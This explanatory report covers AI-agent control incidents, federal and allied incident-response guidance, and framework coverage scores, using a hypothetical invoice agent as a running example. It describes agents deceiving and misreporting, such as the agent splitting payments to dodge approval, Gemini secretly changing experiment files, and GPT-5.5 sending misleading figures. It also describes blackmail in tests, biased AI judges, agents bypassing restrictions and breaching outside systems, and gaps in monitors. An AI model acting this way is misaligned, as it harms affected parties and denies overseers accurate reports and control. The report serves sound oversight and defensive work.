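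Instructions also can't cover every situation in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites. In one type, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of them. The summary adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

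### Why teams of agents missed safety problems

A company might hope that one agent would catch another's mistakes or misconduct. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cooperative agents, none of which had a hidden goal or an instruction to cause harm.

In the main task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even software that treated no one unnecessarily would spend $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

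Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. They repeated the comparison with five models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. The team caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1.

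The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, social psychology's term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Each programmer worked on one part of the software. The teams were less likely to test the whole system, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they found it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average gain from each change over the ordinary team, across the five models. The last column gives the share of each gain that better testing, discovery and fixing could statistically explain.

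| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5, which could be chance | 74% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could edit any part of it. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. These results are a useful warning for companies that add a second agent as a reviewer and assume it will take charge of safety.

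The results were less consistent in other tasks. When teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Together, the document and safety lead nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

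The agents all ran on Claude models, and another Claude model classified what they did. A higher safety score also has a drawback here, since the easiest way to catch more sepsis cases is to treat more healthy people. Still, the intervention is easy to copy. If the invoice company has one agent read invoices and another pay them, it could make one of them responsible for checking the total paid against the invoice and let that agent stop a payment.

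This helps with problems that nobody takes responsibility for, but it protects less against deception because the safety lead is itself an agent. If every agent runs on the same model and that model tends to hide shortcuts, the lead may hide them too.

### Permissions and sandboxes against a deceptive agent

Anthropic divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Permissions and sandboxes mainly limit the damage, and they can do this even when no one knows whether the agent is honest. For example, a payment tool that blocks transfers to unknown accounts does so whether the agent is confused, compromised or deceptive.

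A permission allows an action regardless of its purpose. In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 emailed misleading figures to investors in some runs. In another run, it sent the same figures, then found stronger evidence of fraud and emailed the investors a warning, even though the founder had told it to stop. The agent had the same access in each run. Removing its email access would have prevented both the misleading notice and the warning, but no rule about who may send email could have blocked one and allowed the other. A check on the figures might have stopped the misleading notice, because the company's records contradicted it.

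It also matters which permission is removed. In the AI lab scenario, the project lead had stopped the agent from posting further objections but left it able to change the experiment's files in secret. Lynch and colleagues didn't test whether keeping the discussion open would have prevented the sabotage, so the restriction is only a possible contributing factor. It would be sensible for the invoice company to do the opposite and give its agent an easy way to report a blocked payment but no way around the block.

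A properly configured sandbox limits damage in the same way. The configuration matters because recent models in the Siren tests often tried to use a gap when one existed.

But as with the deleted test in the payment software, a sandbox can't distinguish a repair from sabotage when it allows both. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the change with the task, for example by running a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit.

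### Approval and logs when the agent's account is false

An approval gate delays a harmful action and gives someone a chance to object, but an approver who has only the agent's explanation can't tell a good instalment payment from a bad one.

More specific questions may help. In the AI lab transcript, Gemini left its change out of the summary. Before releasing the results, the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary omitted any changes, and Gemini then disclosed what it had done. The invoice manager could similarly ask, "Did any payment this week cover only part of an invoice?" The AI lab example is only one transcript, and a more determined agent could lie, but a false answer would be clearer evidence than a vague report that everything was routine.

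Having a second AI model give the approval doesn't remove the problem, because that model may also be biased toward a particular outcome. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 27.8% without that statement and 16.7% when the stated consequences were reversed.

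A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate in the first case to 6.7%, but about three-quarters of its responses had no valid answer, mostly because it declined to give one. Declining is much safer than a confident wrong answer, provided the software sends those cases to a person. Under the original definition, judges from other developers had far lower error rates than Mythos Preview, between 1.1% and 14.4%. But the transcripts involved topics that bear on Claude models' values, so this doesn't show that the other judges are more reliable in general.

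An AI that reviews supplier payments has less of an obvious reason to give a false answer. The company can still reduce the risk by asking it a narrow factual question, such as whether payments on this invoice total more than $10,000, instead of whether a payment seems appropriate. Ordinary software can answer the narrow question, so the company doesn't need an AI reviewer for it.

Logs can expose deception even when they don't show the agent's purpose. In the AI lab scenario, the usual records looked normal because the job had finished without errors, but comparing the approved file with the one the job loaded would have exposed the change. Gemini sometimes made similar changes openly, so a log of changed files alone might not distinguish those runs from the secret ones. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare the log with what the agent told the team.

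This comparison can show that a report is false or incomplete, but not why. In the AI lab transcript, Gemini's written reasoning revealed an intention to act secretly, so a monitor reading it could have raised an alarm before the job started. Google's finding on written reasoning is a reason not to rely on such monitoring. For the invoice company, it may be enough to stop payments whenever the agent's report doesn't match the bank's records, and investigate afterwards.

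### Training and testing that only the developer can do

All four controls leave the model unchanged. Training might make the model less likely to deceive anyone, but catalogues rarely list it as something a deployer can adopt, and Kutasov and colleagues show why.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. This only reduced the average misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

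The researchers got equally good results with far less data by training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These conversations didn't involve an agent using tools, but the model still behaved better when it had to act for itself. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

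The invoice company can't do most of this. The document training started from the base model, an early version that hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant, and Anthropic doesn't give customers that version of Claude. The company also lacks the training data, the computing power and the staff to check whether a change made the model worse at something else. Some developers let customers fine-tune a finished model, but those customers have much less control than the original developer. A company can choose a different model, but it can't simply implement a control such as "train the agent not to deceive".

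Companies can test a finished model, but they have trouble checking the developer's own tests. An ordinary customer usually has to rely on whatever the developer publishes, and even specialists may have limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

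A good published score can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A customer who saw only the two blackmail scores could easily think the models were equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even their broader tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried.

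The Berkeley profile divides responsibility for this between model developers, who have to build in safe planning and tool use, and buyers, who assess the risks and put safeguards for agents into their contracts. The invoice company could use its contract to ask what the developer tested, whether the training included similar scenarios, and whether the developer will report new problems. It could also run its own test of the $27,000 invoice and the absent manager. The developer probably hasn't trained the model on that exact situation, so the company may learn more from the result than from another score on a well-known test.

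## US guidance on agents that act without instruction

Agents can do real harm during a test, so the invoice company should connect the payment tool to a fake bank before it tests its agent on a $27,000 invoice. In summer 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and AISI acted against outside systems or people without being told to. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other developers that reported similar incidents.

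In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that these agents especially include unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

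### What counts as a control incident

The ten practices deal with control incidents, in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that compromises a policy or safeguard the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The policy can be implicit, so the company's $10,000 approval rule counts even though nobody wrote down that the agent mustn't split payments.

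"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from an intentional backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model. In both cases the agent is following an attacker's instructions. These actions can be just as harmful, but security teams already have procedures for attacks.

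| What happens at the invoice company | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| Small print on an invoice gets the agent to pay $8,000 to an attacker | No: the attacker directed the payment |
| The agent pays $9,400 on a $94 invoice | Unclear: nobody directed it, but a misreading may not compromise any rule about the task or oversight |
| The agent splits $27,000 to avoid approval and reports that the work was routine | Yes, if the loss of oversight is significant |
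| The agent tries the same split, but the payment software blocks it | Probably a near-miss |

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

Another footnote distinguishes a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident under the federal definition, where a system or information is the target. As recently as May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation (Nelson, 2026), described a working definition that fitted cases where the AI was the victim or target. The new definition largely addresses Anthropic's and Microsoft's complaint that federal definitions didn't suit an authorised agent that causes harm.

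It also covers more than computer security. The footnote's examples include moving physical equipment without authority, contacting outsiders and "executing unauthorized financial transactions." One event can be both kinds of incident, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative. The invoice company's incident form therefore needs a question about what its own agent did.

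NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely in its press release, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The $9,400 payment would probably count under this wording, but a rule broken by an agent inside a sealed test environment might not, because it had no real-world impact. The definition in the guidance is better for catching problems early, since it applies whether or not the action affects an outside party.

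Either way, someone has to establish that nobody gave the instruction. The invoice agent reads text from people outside the company all day, and a line in a supplier's email could have prompted the split payment. To rule that out, an investigator would have to go through everything the agent read before it paid. The company should stop the agent without waiting for the answer.

### Ordinary and new practices

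The ten practices follow five stages of incident management and draw on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. The last column gives a rough judgement of how much each practice requires beyond ordinary security work.

| Stage | Practice | Ordinary or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Mostly ordinary, but designers must also expect the agent to exploit gaps |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Ordinary, apart from criteria for control incidents and near-misses |
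| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Ordinary methods, applied to the organisation's own agent |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing monitors | Partly new, because the agent may influence what its monitor sees |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Ordinary, apart from asking whether anyone instructed the action |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Partly new, because the organisation has to stop its own work |
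| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Partly new, because the same agent goes back to work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Ordinary |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | Ordinary for breaches, new for harm without an intruder |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Ordinary for security flaws, new for an agent's conduct |

### Preparing for an incident

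Any security team would recognize many of the technical controls, such as least privilege, lists of permitted network addresses and a fast way to stop an agent.

The most important new advice is to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." Designers of business software normally consider whether hackers will look for a way around its limits, but not whether the software itself will. If the invoice company had considered this about its agent, it might have noticed the gap in its $10,000 limit. The advice is useful even if the agent has no bad intent, because an agent under a deadline may find the same gap a thief would.

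NIST, NSA and CISA are also concerned about what agents leave behind. They recommend using infrastructure once and then discarding it, limiting communication between agents, and finding and restricting persistence mechanisms, which let an agent's activity continue after it should have ended. They advise organisations to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored. The invoice company rents its model and never handles the weights, but it could check whether its agent can leave notes for later sessions.

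Two other controls would be cheap for the company to adopt. One is to give the agent clear instructions about the task and its limits, which worked well in Anthropic's Siren tests. The other is a control policy that sets out how to respond to particular scenarios, with software to enforce it. For example, if unapproved payments on one invoice exceed $10,000, the policy might require the software to suspend the agent's bank access and alert the manager's deputy.

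The guidance recommends that organisations have both people and AI systems red-team these controls before relying on them, but it limits AI red-teaming to cases where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. This limit seems wise because an AI tester might also exceed its instructions, and its task is to find weaknesses.

The second practice covers severity criteria, drills, independent auditors, and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. A supplier who receives three payments for one invoice might notice the split before the company does, but would need a way to report it. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known auditors, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security firms. An established firm probably knows more about securing networks, and METR more about how models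 behave, so a developer could reasonably hire both.

### Detecting one

Johnson reports that the guidance recommends outside monitoring tools to check that models don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have. Cybersecurity experts said that over the summer the companies' test environments lacked both this kind of monitoring and strong technical controls.

The guidance also cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Johnson. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, preferred combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

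Validating a monitor means checking that it detects the behaviour it is meant to catch, and securing it means keeping the agent from changing, disabling or misleading it. Security teams already protect monitoring tools from intruders, but they don't usually have to protect them from the program being monitored.

### Responding and shutting down

OpenAI had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

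In this case, the monitor worked, but the decision that followed was wrong. Johnson reports that the guidance encourages companies to write shutdown policies that state when to take a model or test offline. With such a policy, on-call staff wouldn't have to weigh an expensive test against a vague worry. A strict policy will sometimes stop a harmless test, but that does much less harm than a breach of another company's systems.

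Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. If the invoice company cuts off the agent after two payments of $9,000, the supplier is still owed $9,000, and someone has to decide whether to pay it. The company also has to save the evidence before it shuts everything down, especially if the infrastructure is deleted after one use, because the files the agent read may be deleted too. Without those files, an investigator may not be able to tell a control incident from a prompt injection.

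### Recovering and reporting

After an ordinary break-in, a security team removes the intruder and restores a clean copy of the system. A clean copy of the invoice agent would contain the same model, which might split the next large invoice in the same way. The seventh practice, verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes, is therefore especially important. The company would have to change the payment rule or the model, then recreate the conditions of the original Friday to test whether the change worked.

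According to Johnson, the guidance calls for senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the relevant risks first. That puts the decision above the team whose deadline depends on restarting. It could also slow those decisions, so staff still need the power to stop an agent without waiting for an executive.

The last three practices cover affected parties, government and the public. Notifying the government is voluntary under the guidance. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had proposed requiring developers of the most capable systems to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment if needed.

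A weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies may have good reasons to stay quiet. Sabin notes that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. A company that saw this might hesitate to report an incident nobody else had noticed. Near-misses are even harder to count, because usually no outsider knows about them. They are also among the most useful events to share, since they reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt.

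### What the guidance leaves for later

NIST, NSA and CISA list incident severity scores as an area for future work, but an action already has to be "significant" to count as a control incident. Their guidance tells organisations to set their own criteria in the meantime, so one company might report an $18,000 split payment while another ignores it. A count of control incidents across companies won't mean much until they use the same scale.

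NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) sets out a separate and wider list of NIST's future work, which came out of a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The list includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The second item would help the invoice company. Its agent's model came from one firm, the agent software perhaps from another, and the approval rule from the company itself. When the agent splits a payment, it isn't obvious which of them should investigate, or whether the company should tell the model's developer, whose other customers may have the same problem.

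### Changes in the UK and Australia

AISI ran a cyber test 122 times across several models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. If every run had carried the same risk, a team that ran the test only ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

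AISI wanted to see what an attacker could do with the agents, so they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Its later changes to internet access, monitoring and test design involve a trade-off, because a test without the internet is safer but may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker. On 1 October, AISI said it could resume most of its evaluations after finishing the first phase of this work, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its pause is a good example of the seventh US practice, although it came before the US guidance.

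Australia's cyber agency published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests of agents' cyber abilities, especially when the agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or when the testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It recommends working out how an agent could misuse its access, issuing short-lived credentials, and testing the emergency shutdown in advance. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is compatible with the US guidance, which recommends clear instructions alongside technical limits.

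For the invoice company, the documents differ mainly in scope. The Australian publication excludes production environments, where agents do real work, and complements the Five Eyes guidance, which covers deployed agents. The US practices at least allow for use by deployers. None of the three governments' documents is binding on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements but hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

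### Whether containment is enough

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI labs quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what agents can do. Verma also argues that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. Johnson reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which gives the argument some support.

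One reply is that some limits, such as a cap on total payments, work even if nobody detects what the agent is doing. The US guidance also includes two practices on detection, and ordinary security monitoring detected activity at both OpenAI and AISI.

But those agents were reaching outside systems, which leaves signs that security teams know how to look for. The split payment looks like routine work, and telling a company to monitor for unexpected activity doesn't help much if it hasn't thought of splitting payments as a problem. Verma's objection therefore seems right about misconduct that looks routine, but too broad as a claim about containment.

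### Outsiders and ordinary deployers

The guidance is written for the organisation running the agent, which may have little connection to the people the agent harms. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed."

Two of the practices do help outsiders by asking organisations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for their reports. However, an outsider gets this help only if the organisation chooses to follow the guidance and learns that its agent was responsible. The outsider can't see the agent's logs and may not know whom to contact.

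The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions also matters little to victims, who see much the same break-in and need to contain it whether a criminal ordered it or an agent went beyond its task. Guidance for defenders can fill part of this gap. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has since issued guidance for organisations facing AI-driven attacks. SANS, a security training organisation, has a self-check that companies can use to see whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what they owe their customers.

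The focus on training and evaluation also leaves out many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent incident reporting should also cover open models and deployed agents. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, that about half of the downloaded tools were designed for unconstrained environments, and that many tools supported finance and business operations. The invoice agent belongs to that last group. NSA urges every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices, but a small company may struggle to find the useful parts in a document about training and testing advanced models.

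A drill would be a good start. On a Friday afternoon, with the manager away, someone could tell the staff that the agent has just sent the second of three $9,000 payments, then time how long they take to cut off its access to the bank.

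## A scoring of sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, the source of the OWASP coverage figures given earlier, ranks 16 frameworks by threat coverage, which may help a company with time to study only one or two. Tam Nguyen, Moses Ndebugre and Dheeraj Arremsetty of Crew Scaler, a US organisation awaiting non-profit status, wrote it in March 2026 in response to NIST's request for information on agents.

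### How 1,700 threats became 193 items

Crew Scaler first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, covering subjects such as tools, memory and human approval. In the second phase, a generative AI model used the description to propose about 1,700 threats, and an expert revised or removed any that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. In the third phase, Crew Scaler planned a literature search for each threat. In the fourth, it scored each of the sixteen frameworks from 1 to 3 on 193 threats in nine categories, for a total of 3,088 scores.

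Each of the 193 items is a heading that groups several threats. The heading on approval and reviewers' attention contains three: approval fatigue, hijacked keyboard shortcuts, and requests that go through automatically if nobody answers. The heading on costs and resource exhaustion contains at least 35. Each counts as one item, so a framework could get credit for a heading after addressing only a small part of it.

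The categories also vary in size. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 items each, together more than half the list. Injection has only seven, although OWASP ranks goal hijack first among its risks for agents. Perfect advice on all seven would add less than four percentage points to a framework's coverage.

Some entries are threats only in a loose sense. In one, customers pass through several support agents before one handles their refund, which is poor service but not obviously a security problem. Crew Scaler acknowledges that its items are plausible risks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities.

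### What OWASP's 65.3% counts

Coverage here includes scores of 2, for indirect guidance, and 3, for a direct mitigation. The counts below follow from Crew Scaler's percentages and its notes on each framework:

| Framework | Items scoring 2 or 3 | Items scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
| US Department of Defense's generative AI toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
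| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |
| AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 98 (50.8%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 94 (48.7%) | 10 (5.2%) |
| AI accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 79 (40.9%) | 0 |

The reported averages fit these counts. If OWASP scores 3 on 28 items, 2 on 98 and 1 on the remaining 67, its average is 347 ÷ 193, or 1.798, which is the figure Crew Scaler gives.

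Crew Scaler scored five OWASP documents together, including the Top 10 and guidance for developers, so a company that uses only the Top 10 shouldn't assume it has 65.3% coverage.

Guidance that counts as indirect may be only loosely related to a threat. The GAO framework dates from 2021 and mainly helps auditors hold federal agencies accountable for their use of AI. It covers 40.9% of the items even though, in Crew Scaler's words, it "provides no specific technical controls." ENISA's framework covers 50.8%, yet Crew Scaler found no guidance in it on prompt injection or the security of approval workflows. General requirements for supervision, monitoring and data security were enough for many scores of 2.

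MITRE ATLAS, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, ranks fourth on coverage but second on direct mitigations. Crew Scaler scored the spring 2025 release, which had 14 attacker tactics and 19 new techniques, including ways to plant false information in documents that an agent searches. ATLAS also includes case studies of real attacks. In one, an attacker hijacks a financial transaction through an office assistant, much as in the planted invoice example.

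ATLAS scored highest of all the frameworks on trust exploitation and workflow design, but Crew Scaler's figures imply that it averaged only about 1.2 across data leakage and non-determinism. The low score on non-determinism isn't surprising, because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when no one is attacking it.

### The weakest categories and the five uncovered items

Non-determinism averaged 1.231 and data leakage 1.340 across the 16 frameworks, on a scale where the lowest score is 1. The data leakage category includes some obscure routes, such as GPU memory and the timing of an agent's planning.

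These averages include frameworks with a much narrower purpose, such as Cisco's guidance on a single protocol for communication between agents. But non-determinism and data leakage remain the weakest categories even when only the best framework in each is counted. Their highest averages were 1.68 and 1.71, compared with at least 1.83 in every other category.

Five items scored 1 in all 16 frameworks:

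- exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits
- data leakage through Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions
- non-determinism in Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in hierarchical task networks, which break a goal into smaller tasks
- "other" risks from misplaced trust among agents

Crew Scaler says these items need new guidance most urgently, but the scores don't support that. The scores show that little has been written about these items, but don't measure whether they cause more harm than the rest. An invoice agent that runs on the simple loop described earlier uses neither planning method. The last item is a catch-all that any framework would struggle to cover.

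The abstract also states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category." Read literally, this conflicts with the scores. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 identity and provenance items, or 41 points in total. That is 22 points more than if every item had scored the minimum of 1. Each item can add at most two points to its minimum, so at least 11 of the 19 items, a majority, must score 2 or 3.

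The sentence may be a confused version of a caption elsewhere in the paper, which says that no category averages 1.6 or more across the frameworks. Crew Scaler treats 1.6 as the point where most frameworks provide meaningful coverage, not where one framework covers most of a category. That threshold is approximate. If nine of the 16 frameworks scored 2 and the others scored 1, the average would be 1.56, which is lower than the 1.578 average for memory poisoning.

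### Who wrote the list and who scored it

The abstract says that "domain experts" validated the threats, but the description of the method mentions only one reviewer, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. Reviewing 1,700 threats at five minutes each would take about 140 hours. One of the ten parts of the technical description is about NVIDIA's agent software, so the list may over-represent threats to systems built with it.

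An AI-generated list isn't necessarily bad, since a model can work through a long description more systematically than most people would. But this list doesn't show which threats matter most, and the scoring counts all 193 equally. For its 2026 Top 10 for language models, OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. That approach may miss harm nobody has noticed, but it gives a company some reason to deal with one risk before another.

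Crew Scaler writes only that "we" scored the frameworks. It doesn't report how many people did the scoring or whether any of them scored the same items independently. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* describes a fairly cheap way to check this. Several raters judge the same 20 to 30 items, chosen from every category, and someone calculates kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

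kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of kappa, but it would reveal serious disagreement.

Disagreement between scorers could easily change this ranking. OWASP leads the next two frameworks by only six items. It scored 2 on 98 items. If a stricter scorer had given it a 1 on 25 of those, its coverage would have fallen to 52.3%, just below the current figure for MITRE ATLAS.

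### Deceptive agents in the 193 items

None of the nine categories is about deception. The method made this omission more likely, because Crew Scaler prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known in single-agent systems, and an agent can deceive alone, for example by splitting a payment and misreporting it.

Some of the threats resemble the invoice agent's conduct, but they involve an attacker. In one, an attacker submits a risky request on Friday to a system that approves requests automatically after two hours, so the action goes ahead before anyone reviews it on Monday. Crew Scaler recommends rejecting unanswered requests by default and passing them to another approver. This is useful when a manager is away, but it doesn't apply to the invoice agent, which never submitted a request. In another threat, an attacker plants instructions for an agent to record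 false figures so that it appears to stay within its budget.

A framework that ignored deception would therefore lose few points, and OWASP probably gained little from its entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour. The 16 frameworks don't include Singapore's ARC or the Berkeley profile, which covers deceptive agents in much more detail. The Five Eyes guidance on agents and the US guidance on control incidents came out after the study.

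### OWASP's crosswalk

Crew Scaler graded how much guidance each framework offers. A crosswalk is simpler, since it only links entries in one list to entries in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and standards from NIST and ISO.

If the invoice company already follows an ISO security standard, the crosswalk can save it a lot of reading. The company can look up which of its existing controls are relevant to rogue agents and show an auditor the evidence it has already collected. OWASP also suggests using the crosswalk to look for gaps in coverage, which is harder to do reliably.

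Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, described an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Each file shows which controls from a given framework address a given vulnerability. In the web tool, users select the frameworks they implement and see the gaps in their coverage, supposedly within 60 seconds.

A summary table in the earlier version compares the 20 frameworks with three OWASP lists, and all 60 cells contain a tick. MITRE ATLAS, ENISA's framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework each have a tick for OWASP's list of agent risks, but Crew Scaler found at least moderate guidance in each for only about half of the threats on its own list. The results are compatible because the lists contain different threats and a tick shows only that someone has linked the framework to the OWASP list.

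The earlier version also included attack tests that users can run and 50 written test cases for the ten agent risks. The web tool also accepts test results. A company that ran these tests would have better evidence than the links provide.

### What a link leaves unproved

NIST (2025) published a crosswalk between its Generative AI Profile and AI Verify, the testing framework from Singapore's IMDA. Its table pairs NIST's action GV-1.3-001, for example, with AI Verify's Safety 4.2.1 and Safety 4.3.1. The pairing shows that someone considered the entries related, but not how much of the NIST action the AI Verify entries satisfy. On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists such tables, NIST cautions that a listing doesn't imply that either document "comprehensively covers the contents of the other."

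Suppose a crosswalk links OWASP's entry on rogue agents to AC-06, the least-privilege control in NIST's general catalogue. The invoice company might draw several conclusions from that link:

| Conclusion | How to check it | Is it true for the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The control is relevant to the risk | Read both entries in full | Yes: limited access reduces the harm a rogue agent can do |
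| The control covers the whole risk | Compare it with each way an agent could go rogue | No: an agent can misuse access that it needs |
| The company has the control | Inspect the agent's permissions | Yes: it can pay only suppliers in the database |
| The control would stop the split payment | Recreate the situation in a trial | No: all three payments go through |

The link supports only the first conclusion, and even that may be wrong. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* describes how the company, which sells crosswalks, withdrew 72 of them and rechecked 23,003 links that an automated process had produced. It rejected 12,944 of the links, or 56%. One requirement was that a company notify customers within 72 hours when someone accessed their data. Its title sounded like a restriction on access, and the process had linked it to access controls in eight frameworks.

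That error rate comes from one vendor's process, so it can't be used to estimate how many of OWASP's links are wrong. But it shows that counting links can't establish whether they make sense. Software can easily detect a link to a control that doesn't exist, a mistake that the Cloud Security Alliance warns AI models make. But a person, or a good enough model, has to read both entries to detect a link to a real but irrelevant control.

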